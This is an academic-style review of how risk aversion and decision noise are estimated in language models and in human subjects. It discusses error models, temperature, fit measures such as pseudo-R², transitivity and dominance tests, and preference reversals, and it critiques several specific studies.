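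An error-free agent with r above 1.36 would take the sure amount every time. The average estimates for GPT-4o are 1.387 in Sydney and 1.620 in Hong Kong, where the payoffs were 100 times larger but the crossovers were the same. Agents with those two values of r have identical preferences on all nine menus, so the gap between the estimates must come from errors or from the estimation method. Both estimates are consistent with a model that nearly always chose the sure amount.

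GPT-4o still looks more risk-averse than the human respondents, who averaged 0.420 in Sydney and 0.765 in Hong Kong, but the data do not show by how much. For o1-mini, the comparison depends on the city. With a score of 0.509 in Hong Kong, it was less risk-averse than people there, but it was more risk-averse than people in Sydney, Dhaka and Nanjing. Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both models are generally more risk-averse than people.

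Switching the prompt from English to Chinese also raised GPT-4o's r, from 0.357 to 0.951 for the Nanjing respondents. This change is well within the range the Nanjing menus can measure and corresponds to choosing the safer option on seven of ten menus instead of five. For the Hong Kong respondents, the same switch raised r from 1.620 to 1.654, which would not change an error-free choice on any menu.

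### How researchers combine repeated answers

Song and colleagues asked each question three times and kept the majority answer. If a model picks an option with probability p, the majority picks it with probability p²(3 − 2p), so an answer a model gives 20% of the time becomes the majority answer about 10% of the time. Majority voting therefore makes a language model look more precise than it would if it answered each question once, as the human respondents did.

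Noisier human answers could bias the comparison with people in either direction, depending on the list. In Dhaka, a risk-neutral respondent should choose the safe option on only two of ten menus, so people's extra errors would make them look more risk-averse than they were. The human average there was 0.310, against 0.825 for GPT-4o, so these errors probably do not explain the gap in Dhaka.

Corazzini and colleagues used their 100 answers per question to find Qwen's certainty equivalent for each lottery, then chose the coefficients that minimised the squared errors in the certainty equivalents. This assumes that a miss of five units should count equally for a small gamble and a large one. If an agent's errors grow in proportion to the stakes, a 10% error at 200 counts a hundred times as much as a 10% error at 20. The method also doesn't use how quickly Qwen's answers change around the indifference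 point, which could have provided an estimate of λ.

Ge and colleagues presented each pair of gambles in both orders. Conversational models usually gave the same answer when a prompt was repeated, but often changed it when the options swapped places. The fitted model has no term for position, so it can only treat those changes as noise. This may be part of the reason why the precision for gains was 181 for DeepSeek's conversational model but 832 for its reasoning model. (Buchanan and Foster's mirrored menus avoid this problem.)

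Marks and Vollberg mainly asked whether a model's ratings of how outcomes would feel explained its choices better than money did. They pooled 30 runs of each model. When Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier ratings, a choice model based on those ratings beat the pooled utility models by 408 points on BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. But it did not beat prospect theory fitted to each run separately. The pooled models assume that all 30 runs have the same preferences, so the ratings may have improved the fit only by distinguishing one run from another.

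Some of their other results make a tremble model worth trying. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the gamble 83.5% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 10.8% of the time when it had the lower. For a risk-neutral agent with a tremble rate of 0.14, those rates would be 86% and 14%. A logit model could produce similar averages. The two models differ mainly in whether errors are concentrated on close choices, which other researchers could check using the public trial-by-trial data.

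Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble 31.9% of the time when it paid more on average than the sure option and 22.8% of the time when it paid less. None of the five value models fitted its choices well. An agent that preferred the sure option on nearly every menu, but picked the option it didn't prefer about a quarter of the time, would behave in much the same way. Position or wording might also explain the choices.

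### Does a lower temperature make the preference steadier?

Yee and Koh recommend temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7 for measuring traits such as loss aversion. They tested temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 and compared the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their average. It was below 0.15 at temperatures up to 0.7 and between 0.30 and 0.45 at 1.

Sampling noise alone could produce a drop of this size. Suppose that a model answers in one token and that its preference is the same at every τ, with the preferred option always scoring 4 higher than the alternative. The model picks the alternative 1.8% of the time at τ = 1, 0.33% at τ = 0.7 and 0.03% at τ = 0.5. The standard deviation of its choices falls by a factor of about 2.3 between τ = 1 and τ = 0.7, which would take a coefficient of variation from 0.30 to 0.13.

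Lower variance at a lower temperature is therefore not evidence of a steadier preference. One of Yee and Koh's four conditions for a valid measurement is that repeated estimates with the same prompt vary by less than some threshold. A researcher can meet that condition just by turning down the temperature, even if the model is choosing based on an option's position or some other irrelevant feature.

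A lower temperature reduces random errors, so the estimates need fewer answers and noise distorts a simple count or threshold less. But the answers also give less information about the strength of each preference, and for a model that reasons before answering, the estimates at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 may describe different behaviour.

The recommendation makes more sense given Yee and Koh's aim, which was to give simulated investors particular traits through prompts. Someone who wants an agent with a loss aversion of 2.25 has good reason to keep the variation small. The results are less informative about models' default attitudes, because even the baseline prompt described an analytical investor who decides by expected value. The low baseline estimates of L therefore partly reflect that instruction. A prompt describing an investor who finds losses particularly painful raised the estimates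 to between 2.10 and 3.00.

Temperature can also differ between models without the researcher knowing. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but OpenAI's reasoning models accept only their default of 1, and Kimi K2.5's temperature also appears to be fixed. If the models followed a logit model exactly, this would change λ but not L. The precision of GPT-5.2 still can't be compared directly with that of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

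### Rankings without a utility function

Sun and colleagues avoid many of these problems by not estimating r or L at all. They gave six language models and 100 people three simulated tasks: flying a drone through wind and obstacles, deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment, and dividing money between three assets. In each task the agent rated the risk from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed in one of five categories from cautious (1) to aggressive (5). Ordered logit then estimated how likely each category was at each risk rating. An agent's risk attitude is the average expected category over the whole range of ratings:

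A = ∫ E(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1,

where x is the risk rating divided by 100 and E(x) is the expected category at that rating. A higher A means a more aggressive agent. Because the method uses no CRRA utility, it also avoids the reversals that CRRA causes in a logit model.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. From most cautious to most aggressive, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, xAI's Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

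The agreement is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the rankings were random, five models chosen in advance would have the same order in all three tasks once in 14,400 times. Sun and colleagues excluded Grok 4 after seeing the results, but even if they could have excluded any one of the six models, the chance is at most about one in 2,400.

It is less clear that the stable trait is a risk attitude, because the rankings could instead reflect a consistent way of using the 0–100 scale. A model that habitually gives low ratings might rate a situation's risk at 40 when another model rates it at 70. If both then act equally cautiously, the first will seem more cautious relative to its rating, and this will happen in every task.

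Noise can affect these scores much as it affects a count of safe choices. Picking a random category 40% of the time pulls an agent's score towards 3. A score that would otherwise be 1.8 rises to about 2.3, making the agent look more aggressive than an error-free agent with a score of 2.2. Grok 4 was the least consistent of the six. At similar risk ratings in the medical task, it picked its most common category only 66% of the time, compared with 91–100% for the others. But such random errors would move Grok 4 towards the middle of the rankings, so they do not explain why it came first in two tasks and last in the other.

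The drone task may be the weaker measure. Sun and colleagues count an agent as more cautious if it makes more vertical moves relative to forward ones while the wind is blowing. But the wind pushes the drone horizontally, which vertical moves cannot correct. The measure may partly reflect how an agent gets around walls. The agent also rates the danger only after the flight, when it knows how many times it crashed.

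Sun and colleagues also report that the models' risk attitudes span a much narrower range than people's, and suggest that safety training has made the models more alike. Some of that difference would appear even if models and people varied equally, because six agents usually span a narrower range than a hundred. The human estimates may also be noisier, and therefore more spread out, because people had at most 15 minutes for each task while every model completed 100 trials.

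## Does a poor fit mean that the agent has no risk preference?

A poor fit is weak evidence against a risk preference, because checking the fit tests the preference together with the rest of the model. The model also assumes a utility function, an error model and a list of things that can influence a choice, usually only payoffs and probabilities. A poor fit doesn't show which of these assumptions is wrong.

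A researcher has to account for other causes of a poor fit before concluding that the agent has no stable preference. One is the utility function. Claude Opus 5, for example, discounted even-odds gambles more heavily as the stakes rose. Its choices were orderly, but CRRA cannot describe them with a single r. The error model can also be at fault. A random-parameter model without a tremble gives a likelihood of zero to an agent that takes $5 over $6 once in a thousand choices. Position bias can also ruin the fit of a model that leaves it out. Even a model whose assumptions are all true can score badly.

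### What a fit score depends on

A common measure of fit is McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares the log-likelihood of the fitted model with that of a coin toss:

R² = 1 − ln L(model)/ln L(coin toss).

It is 0 if the model predicts no better than a coin toss and 1 if the model gives every observed choice a probability of 1.

Suppose the true model gives one option a 60% probability on every menu. Over many choices, its average log-likelihood per choice is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.673. The figure for a coin toss is ln 0.5 = −0.693, so R² is 1 − 0.673/0.693, or about 0.03. No other model can do better on average, because this one generated the choices. If the true model gives one option a 70% probability on every menu, R² is 0.12, and at 90% it is 0.53.

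The score therefore depends heavily on the menus. For example, a logit agent with r = 0.5 and λ = 0.75 might choose between lottery X ($60 with probability 0.1, otherwise $1) and a sure amount. The correct model gets an R² of about 0.89 when the sure amount is $20, 0.12 when it is $5, and zero when it is $2.80, where the agent is indifferent. Menus near indifference produce the worst scores even though they help a great deal in locating r.

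Omitting an influence can lower R² even more. In the earlier example, a language model with a slight preference for Y and a strong position bias picked Y 98% of the time when Y was first and 12% when it was second. If the researcher shuffles the order but leaves it out of the statistical model, the best prediction is a 55% chance of Y in every trial, and R² is below 0.01. Adding a term for order raises R² to about 0.67, although the preference for Y is the same in both analyses.

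A high R² can be just as misleading as a low one. Suppose an agent always answers A. If A is the safe option on every menu, a model with a high enough r and λ predicts every choice, and R² approaches 1. If A is the safe option on only half the menus, the choices have no relation to the payoffs, and R² is zero. The agent behaves the same way in both experiments and has no risk preference in either.

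A fairer benchmark is the best score any model could achieve. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) estimates this limit with a lookup table that predicts the average past outcome for each case. In one task with strings of coin flips that people had made up, the lowest achievable squared error was 0.2422, while always guessing 50% gives 0.25, so even the best possible theory would reduce the error by only about 3%. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) also scores theories by how much of the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable prediction they close. For a language model, a researcher can measure the limit directly by presenting each menu many times.

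### Two studies that judge language models by fit

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, argue that researchers should interpret a utility model's coefficients only if it predicts the language model's choices well. They had six language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choose between randomly generated pairs of lotteries with expected values from $100 to $1,000. They then fitted ten families of utility function, including CRRA, CARA and prospect theory, and checked how often the best one predicted new choices.

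The best family predicted 93.88% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 82.72% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before instruction tuning, it predicted about 70% and 75% for the same two models. It predicted 74% for a mathematics model and only 60.12% for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Wang, Li and Chen conclude that no utility function describes the untuned and reasoning models well, and that they seem to decide in a more complicated way.

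Wang, Li and Chen's rule of checking the fit first is sensible, but the low scores don't establish that an agent has no risk preference. All ten families use the same logit error model, which has no term for position or trembles. An agent with a perfectly stable CRRA preference and a tremble rate of 0.4 would also score 60%. They note that randomness keeps accuracy below 100%, but with one answer per question they can't tell how far below.

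Comparing utility families also partly compares error models. Epstein–Zin utility, which gave the best fit for three of the six language models, is a theory of payments spread over time. For a single lottery, the study's formula reduces to an increasing function of the CRRA certainty equivalent, so it ranks lotteries exactly as CRRA does and differs only in the scale on which the noise enters.

That difference in scale can determine which family fits better. The Epstein–Zin estimate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corresponds to an r of about 3.5. One of the study's sample questions offers a choice between a 60% chance of $500 (otherwise $200) and a 30% chance of $1,000 (otherwise $50). An agent with this r values the options at about $273 and $58, so its choice should be easy. But CRRA utilities are tiny at such a high r, and if payoffs enter the formula in dollars, λ has to be about 190,000 for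 logit to predict the first option 95% of the time. The study's prior distribution for λ puts 95% of its weight below 4, where the predicted probability is practically 50%. CRRA could therefore fit a strongly risk-averse model badly even if the model's preferences were exactly CRRA.

#### Probabilities in words

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether prospect theory describes the choices of seven language models. They used 35 menus from a well-known experiment in Vietnam and collected 256 answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. They counted a fit as reliable if R² was at least 0.10 and the predicted choice rates differed from the observed rates by at most 0.20 on average. In the table, L again stands for loss aversion and γ for the distortion of probabilities.

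| Model | r | L | γ | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.40 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.134 | 0.225 |

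Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B fail both criteria, which Wang, Lin and colleagues take as a sign of a deep mismatch with prospect theory. But meeting the criteria doesn't make a model's estimates believable. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest error, yet its L is 0.01, which would mean that it gives almost no weight to losses. That value and the 4.00 for GPT-5 mini appear to be the limits of the fitting program's search range.

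The values of r are also hard to interpret, because Wang, Lin and colleagues fix the noise parameter λ at 1. The utility model can then represent random choices only by flattening the utility function, which means pushing r towards 1. A language model that chose at random from every menu would therefore look quite risk-averse.

The design also makes label bias hard to detect. The safer option was labeled K on all 35 menus, and the researchers shuffled the order of the menus but not the letters. A language model biased toward the letter K would look risk-averse, and its choices could fit well.

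Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "very unlikely". For each open-weight model, they had first estimated the numerical probability that the model treated as equivalent to each phrase. Estimates of r mostly changed little, but those of L and γ changed a lot. Across the four versions with words, L ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 for Mistral-7B and from 0.95 to 2.01 for Qwen2.5-32B.

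This is some evidence that the estimates depend on how the question is worded, but the phrases were not always good substitutes for the percentages. By the study's own mapping, the phrases that replaced 10% and 90% for Qwen2.5-32B correspond to about 32% and 68% after rescaling to add up to 100%. The match was much closer for Qwen2.5-14B, and its L still rose from 1.91 to as much as 2.85. However, the original estimate of 1.91 came from one of the two fits that had failed.

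R² can be low even when the fitted model's predictions are close to the agent's choice rates. When only the riskier option had its probabilities in words, Mistral-7B got an R² of 0.056, below the threshold, but the predictions missed its choice rates by only 0.067 on average. Its choices were close to evenly split, so there was little variation for any model to explain.

The fit for Qwen2.5-7B had an R² of about zero and an average error of 0.387. The fitted parameters predict nearly 50% on every menu, so the agent's actual choice rates must have differed from 50% by about 39 points on average. It answered most menus quite consistently, and a choice model that reproduced its choice rates would have had an R² of at least 0.49. Something systematic drove those answers, although it may have had little to do with risk.

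The confidence intervals don't reflect these problems, because Wang, Lin and colleagues compute them by simulating new choices from the fitted model, which assumes that the model is right. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B's r is only 0.41 to 0.42, even though the fitted model misses Llama's choice rates by a third on average.

### Tests that need fewer assumptions

A researcher can test for a stable preference without choosing a utility function. The simplest test is dominance, which applies regardless of the agent's risk attitude.

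Transitivity is another. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that an agent that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. Fechner agents always satisfy this, and so do trembling-hand agents with a tremble rate below one half. (Buchanan and Foster checked dominance and transitivity before they estimated any risk coefficients.)

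A violation still doesn't prove that the agent's preferences are intransitive. Suppose an agent's reasoning leads it to rank the options A, B, C in a third of conversations, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. Every ranking is consistent, but the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. A stricter test adds up these three probabilities. A single ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences, so the total for any mixture of rankings is at most 2, and trembles cannot raise it above that. If the agent made each choice 80% of the time, the total would be 2.4, and no mixture of consistent rankings could explain it.

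#### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions help to separate errors from real violations. In the true-and-error model that Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, uses, each person has a true preference that stays the same during a short session, and gives the wrong answer with probability e. Suppose that 100 people answer a menu twice, 75% of the answers are A, and 20 people change their answer. People change their answer when they err exactly once, so

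2e(1 − e) = 0.2,

and e is 0.113. If p is the share of people who truly prefer A, then p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.75, which gives a p of 0.82. If everyone truly preferred A and all the B answers were errors, e would be 0.25 and we would expect about 37 people to change their answer. With only 20 changes, some people must really prefer B.

The estimate of 0.82 assumes that both kinds of error are equally likely. Without that assumption, any p from about 0.65 to 0.85 fits perfectly, but a p of 1 still doesn't.

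Birnbaum applied the method to 220 students. One menu offered a sure $8 or a gamble that was equally likely to pay $10, $9 or $8. The gamble could not pay less than the sure $8, yet 25% of answers were for the sure $8. After correcting for error, Birnbaum estimated that 18% of students truly preferred it. This estimate was 45% among the 89 students who most often took sure things on other menus, and 3% among the other 131. On two menus where the sure $8 was the better option, an estimated 4% and 7% of all students truly preferred the worse one. Birnbaum suggests that some risk-averse people were looking for the safe option without comparing the payoffs.

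A fit alone could easily mislead us about these students, because a CRRA model with a very high r could predict most of the choices made by someone who takes every sure thing. But no value of r makes a sure $8 better than a gamble that pays at least $8, so taking the sure $8 on the dominance menu must have a cause other than risk aversion.

The method needs some changes to work for language models. Answers from separate conversations with the same prompt are independent draws, so a language model that picks A 75% of the time will change its answer 37.5% of the time, whatever causes that split. A researcher could instead treat each version of the prompt, with its own wording and option order, as a separate person. If answers to the same version change less often than the pooled share implies, the versions must be producing different choice rates. In an extreme case, listing order completely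 determined Gemma 4 31B's choices in Foster's matching-pennies experiment.

#### How much of the data can a model account for?

Apesteguia and Ballester (2021), in *Separating Predicted Randomness from Residual Behavior*, measure fit as the largest fraction of the data that a model can account for. They divide the observed choice probabilities into two parts, which *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) writes in this form:

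observed = (1 − ε) × model + ε × residual.

The residual can be any behaviour at all, and the aim is to find the parameters that make ε as small as possible.

The earlier agent picks X 60% of the time over a sure $3 and 30% of the time over a sure $5. An expected-utility model with no noise and an r between 0.19 and 0.46 predicts X on the $3 menu and the sure amount on the $5 menu. The agent makes those choices 60% and 70% of the time. Because ε has to be the same on both menus, the model accounts for 60% of the data. A logit model can reproduce both rates, so it accounts for all of the data.

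This measure avoids the main problem with pseudo-R², because a true model that predicts 60% on every menu accounts for 100% of the data. But a single badly predicted menu can determine the result, and a sufficiently flexible model can account for anything.

### Comparing choices with stated values

A stable preference should also show up in different kinds of question. A researcher can ask people to choose between a gamble and $5, or ask what sure amount they value as much as the gamble. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher value on the riskier one. Economists call these preference reversals, and many have treated them as evidence against stable preferences. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* objects that judging by eye whether reversals look random "amounts to testing a stochastic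 model without specifying it".

Noise alone can make the two methods disagree, even when a person's preference is the same in both tasks. Suppose she truly values a gamble at $10 and can take a sure $12 instead. If the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 in her choices and $2 in her stated values, she chooses the $12 about 69% of the time but states a value below $12 about 84% of the time.

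*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that if noise is symmetric, pushing answers up as often as down, a person with a stable preference for the safe option should favour it more than half the time in both tasks. The same holds for groups if preferences are also symmetric and independent of the noise. The paper applies this and other tests to 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies.

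| What the test requires | Assumptions besides stable preferences | Rejected, earlier research | Rejected, recent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares choosing and valuing the safe option more | Noise is identical in both tasks | 56% | 56% |
| Both shares on the same side of one half | Noise and preferences are symmetric and independent | 20% | 12% |
| Shares no more than 50 points apart | Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

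So 80–90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences on the middle test. But that test allows so many combinations of shares that it would miss many real differences.

The recent studies also recorded choices and values from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted these experiments into 84 groupings, each built around one valuation task, and assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed. They rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were equal in 65 groupings (77%) with one estimation method and 69 (82%) with another.

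Choices suggested more risk aversion than stated values in about half of the groupings, and less in the other half. But people tended to look more risk-averse in their choices when they compared a sure amount with a two-payoff gamble, and more risk-averse in their stated values when the gamble had three payoffs.

The stronger test is still a joint test, because it also assumes a normal distribution. Stated values were not symmetric, with a median $2.77 above their mean, and this may explain some of the rejections. The pattern by question type is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the task affects how people respond to risk. Even so, the two measures have a lot in common, since the estimated correlation between a person's preferences in the two tasks is at least about 0.3 to 0.4 in most groupings.

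This test would be cleaner with language models, because a researcher can repeat both tasks many times with the same agent. Suppose a model chooses $5 over X in 70 of 100 conversations. If it has a stable preference and its noise is symmetric, most of the values it states for X in another 100 conversations should be below $5. The researcher doesn't need to specify a utility function or assume that the two tasks are equally noisy.

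### Constructed preferences and simple rules

Slovic and other psychologists concluded from preference reversals that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when someone asks. On this view, the wording of the question, the response format and the other options help determine the answer.

The constructed-preference view also seems plausible for language models, since changing only the format moved Buchanan and Foster's estimate of β for Llama 3.1 8B almost to zero. But an agent could construct its preferences the same way every time it sees a given format. A utility model would then fit very well within each format, with coefficients that differ between formats. The fit in any one format is therefore poor evidence for or against this view.

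Agents might also switch between simple rules and have no utility function at all. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) describes human choices with twelve fixed rules. Some compare the most extreme payoffs, for example, and others compare the most likely ones. Each rule has a weight, and it either recommends one option or abstains. The predicted probability of choosing an option is the total weight of the rules that recommend it, divided by the total weight of the rules that don't abstain. The weights change with features of the menu, such as how complicated the trade-off is.

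On thousands of menus from an online experiment, Seror's model predicted choice rates with a mean squared error of 0.0117. A neural network built on expected utility had an error of 0.0222, and the best benchmark, a more flexible neural network, had 0.0114. Seror's model closes about 97% of the gap between the two networks. To check for overfitting, Seror also fitted the model and the best benchmark to shuffled data, which had no real patterns to find. Seror's model could not fit the shuffled data, but the flexible network fitted it to a substantial degree. The flexible network also did much worse than Seror's model when both were applied to a separate data set.

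These results make rule switching a serious alternative to expected utility, at least for people. They don't show that people actually use twelve rules. About half of the weight goes to two attention rules, which represent people who consider only one of the options, so much of the success may come from describing inattention well. Fitting the model adjusts the weights on the rules but not the rules, which have no adjustable parameters. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses a similar set of rules and leaves out probability weighting because it would require estimating a curvature.

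An agent that reasons before answering could easily behave like this, for example by comparing expected values in some chains of reasoning and focusing on the most likely payoff in others. Its choices would be predictable, and a researcher could estimate an r from them. But that r would probably fail to predict choices on new menus where the two lines of reasoning led to different options than they did on the original menus.

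### What evidence would support "no preference"?

The claim that an agent has no risk preference could mean that payoffs don't affect its choices. To test this, a researcher could offer X against sure amounts from $2 to $20, showing each option equally often in each position and under each label. With 1,000 answers per menu, the standard error of each choice rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. If the share choosing X stayed the same as the sure amount changed, and the agent also picked $5 over $6 half the time, payoffs would have little or no influence on its choices, whatever utility function or error model the researcher assumed.

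Poorly fitting agents often don't meet this standard. Llama 4 Maverick still gambled somewhat more often when the gamble paid more on average, even though none of Marks and Vollberg's value models fitted it well. An agent that always takes the sure amount is different, because its choices would also stay the same as that amount changed. It could be extremely risk-averse if it passes the dominance test, but if it takes a sure $8 over a gamble that pays $8, $9 or $10, it is probably following a rule.

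The claim could also mean that the agent responds to payoffs but has no risk attitude that carries over across forms of the question. Testing this requires several wordings and formats with the same payoffs and probabilities. If an agent chose $5 over X 80% of the time in one wording and 20% in another, with option order balanced in both, no single preference with symmetric noise could explain it. One such reversal might come from a confusing prompt. The case would be much stronger if reversals were common across reasonable wordings, and if the estimated certainty equivalents differed as much between wordings as between agents. The result should also hold under more than one utility function and error model. Such an agent could still have a pseudo-R² close to 1 within every wording.

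## Which error model should be fitted, and how can an experiment tell them apart?

Error models that fit the same choices almost equally well can make very different predictions about new choices. A fair comparison therefore requires fitting each model to some choices and scoring its predictions on others. None of the language model studies described so far has compared error models this way, so the best evidence comes from studies of people.

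### Which model predicts people best?

In *Stochastically more risk averse*, Wilcox compared four error models on the choices of the 80 people in Hey and Orme's experiment. Every payoff was £0, £10, £20 or £30, and each menu used three of these amounts. Wilcox fitted the models to the menus that paid £0, £10 or £20 and those that paid £0, £10 or £30, then used them to predict choices on the menus that paid £10, £20 or £30. The three groups used the same probabilities and differed only in their payoffs. This was a hard test because people chose the safer gamble 76% of the time in the first two groups and only 38% of the time in the third.

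The table gives log-likelihoods, and values closer to zero are better. A model that gave each option a probability of one half would score about −2,773 on the 4,000 held-out choices. Contextual utility divides the utility difference by the range of utilities in the menu, and the ratio version of logit depends on the ratio of the two utilities.

| Error model | Fit to all three groups, expected utility | Fit to all three groups, rank-dependent theory | Held-out group, expected utility | Held-out group, rank-dependent theory |
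|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | −5,311 | −5,208 | −2,409 | −2,395 |
| Ratio version of logit | −5,449 | −5,306 | −2,373 | −2,450 |
| Contextual utility | −5,297 | −5,190 | −2,303 | −2,281 |
| Random-parameter | −5,348 | −5,218 | −2,357 | −2,336 |

In the first two columns, the theory of preference matters more than the error model. Rank-dependent theory improves the fit by at least 104 points, while switching among the three best error models changes it by at most 51. The error model matters more on the held-out menus, where rank-dependent theory gains at most 21 points but contextual utility beats ordinary logit by 107 points under expected utility and 113 under rank-dependent theory. Contextual utility's lead over every rival on those menus is statistically significant.

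This is good evidence for contextual utility, but it isn't direct evidence about CRRA. Wilcox estimated the utilities of £20 and £30 separately instead of assuming a formula, so the random-parameter model needed a joint distribution for two random utilities. Part of that model's 54-point deficit may come from the distribution Wilcox used.

Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making Under Risk*, also found that contextual utility predicted best. They gave Greek students a ten-row price list twice, once with payoffs of up to €3.85 and once with every payoff multiplied by five. They fitted each model to all the students but one, predicted the omitted student's 20 choices, and repeated this for each of the 84 students. Under expected utility with probit noise, dividing by the utility range improved the total score from −759 to −734.

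That improvement comes from how the two models treat the change in stakes, which is the only way they differ here. All ten rows of a list have the same payoffs, so the range is constant within a list and λ can absorb it. At the estimated r of 0.68, ordinary probit predicts that multiplying the stakes by five multiplies utility differences by 5^0.32, or about 1.67, which should make people noticeably more consistent. Contextual utility predicts no change, and it fitted better. A random-parameter model under CRRA also predicts no change, so although Drichoutis and Lusk didn't fit one, their result favours it over ordinary probit on this point.

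Drichoutis and Lusk stress that their estimates of r ranged from −0.63 to 0.69, depending on the specification. This makes the error model look more influential than it was. With expected utility alone, all four estimates were between 0.58 and 0.68. The extremes come from mixture models, which divide the choices between expected utility and rank-dependent theory. With probit noise, the mixture assigned 14% of choices to expected utility with an r of −0.63, and 86% to rank-dependent theory with an r of 0.67. With logit noise, it assigned 85% to expected utility with an r of 0.69, and 15% to rank-dependent theory with an r of −0.56. The two mixtures seem to have found much the same two groups of choices and swapped their labels. (The paper calls the two error models Fechner and Luce, but its formulas are those of probit and logit.)

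The study provides little evidence on trembles. None of its models included a tremble, and Drichoutis and Lusk lost their most direct evidence when they dropped 16 of their original 100 students for failing a check in which one option was plainly better.

### Do more risk-averse people make fewer errors?

A logit model with CRRA utility and one λ for everyone predicts that errors eventually become more common as risk aversion rises. *Does decision error decrease with risk aversion?* (Bruner, 2016) tested this with 106 people. Two price lists measured each person's risk aversion. One offered a choice between $5 and a chance of $10 that rose from 10% to 100%, and the other offered a choice between $5 and an even chance of a prize that rose from $2 to $20. A third list paired the gambles from matching rows, which always have the same expected value. In the second row, for example, people chose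 between a 20% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $4. Every risk-averse person should prefer the $4 gamble.

Only about a third of the risk-averse people chose the safer gamble every time, but those who had seemed more risk-averse on the first two lists made fewer errors on the third. An earlier version of the paper, *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance* (Bruner, 2007), reported that 76% of risk-averse people and 96% of very risk-averse people chose the safer gamble at least seven times out of ten. Someone choosing by coin toss would do so 17% of the time.

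The pattern supports monotone error models, but differences in noise between people could also produce it. Suppose a very risk-averse person makes many errors. On the first two lists, these errors pull the number of safe choices towards five, so the person looks closer to risk-neutral. On the third list, they also make more errors than other people. Measured risk aversion and errors would then be negatively correlated even if true risk aversion had no effect on errors.

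Errors also depend on the task. Belzil and Jagelka (2025) found in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* that people's decision noise changes with how demanding the effort is and what they gain from it. They estimate that, on a complex but commonly used task, ignoring errors caused by inattention biases the median person's estimated risk aversion by 50%. So a tremble rate measured on simple menus may be too low for complicated ones.

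Rankings of error models for people may not carry over to language models. A person's errors come partly from fatigue and inattention, while a language model's answers vary because of token sampling, differing reasoning paths, and sensitivity to wording. The methods for comparing error models carry over better. One of their main limitations with people is the number of answers a researcher can collect, and language models remove that limitation.

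### How many answers are enough?

With too few answers, even the true model can predict badly. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated 100 experiments in which 68 people each made 100 choices, and scored predictions by their log-likelihood on 3,400 held-out choices per experiment. Giving each option a probability of one half would score −2,357. When the simulated people followed a random-parameter model, their true choice probabilities scored about −1,980, but the same model fitted to each person separately usually scored between −5,200 and −3,200. The fitted models often gave very low probabilities to the choices people made, which lowers the log-likelihood sharply.

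Small samples can also lead a test to select the wrong model. In the same simulations, a standard test on the held-out menus favoured logit over the true random-parameter model in nearly every experiment, significantly in 45 of the 100. On the menus used for fitting, the test nearly always favoured the true model. One reason is that the random-parameter model had a parameter that affected choices on the fitting menus but not on the held-out ones, so estimating it did not help predict the held-out choices.

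Simpler models generally scored better on held-out data. Wilcox's logit agents answered at random 6.5% of the time, yet leaving the tremble out of the fitted logit model improved its typical held-out score from −2,668 to −2,326. Random-parameter models, however, usually did better with a tremble. Wilcox also pooled the 68 real participants, estimating how the parameters were distributed across them instead of fitting each person separately. This improved the random-parameter model's held-out score from −4,777 to −2,002.

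Wilcox doesn't say how many choices would be enough, which depends on the model and the menus. Even the simplest version estimated three parameters per person: two utilities and λ. With CRRA and well-placed menus, estimating r alone takes far fewer answers. For example, five menus could each offer lottery X, which pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, against a sure $2, $3, $4, $5 or $6. For a random-parameter agent with r = 0.4, λ = 6 and a known tremble rate of 0.02, the standard error of r is about 0.2/√n, where n is the number of answers per menu. That is about 0.04 with twenty answers per menu and 0.006 with a thousand.

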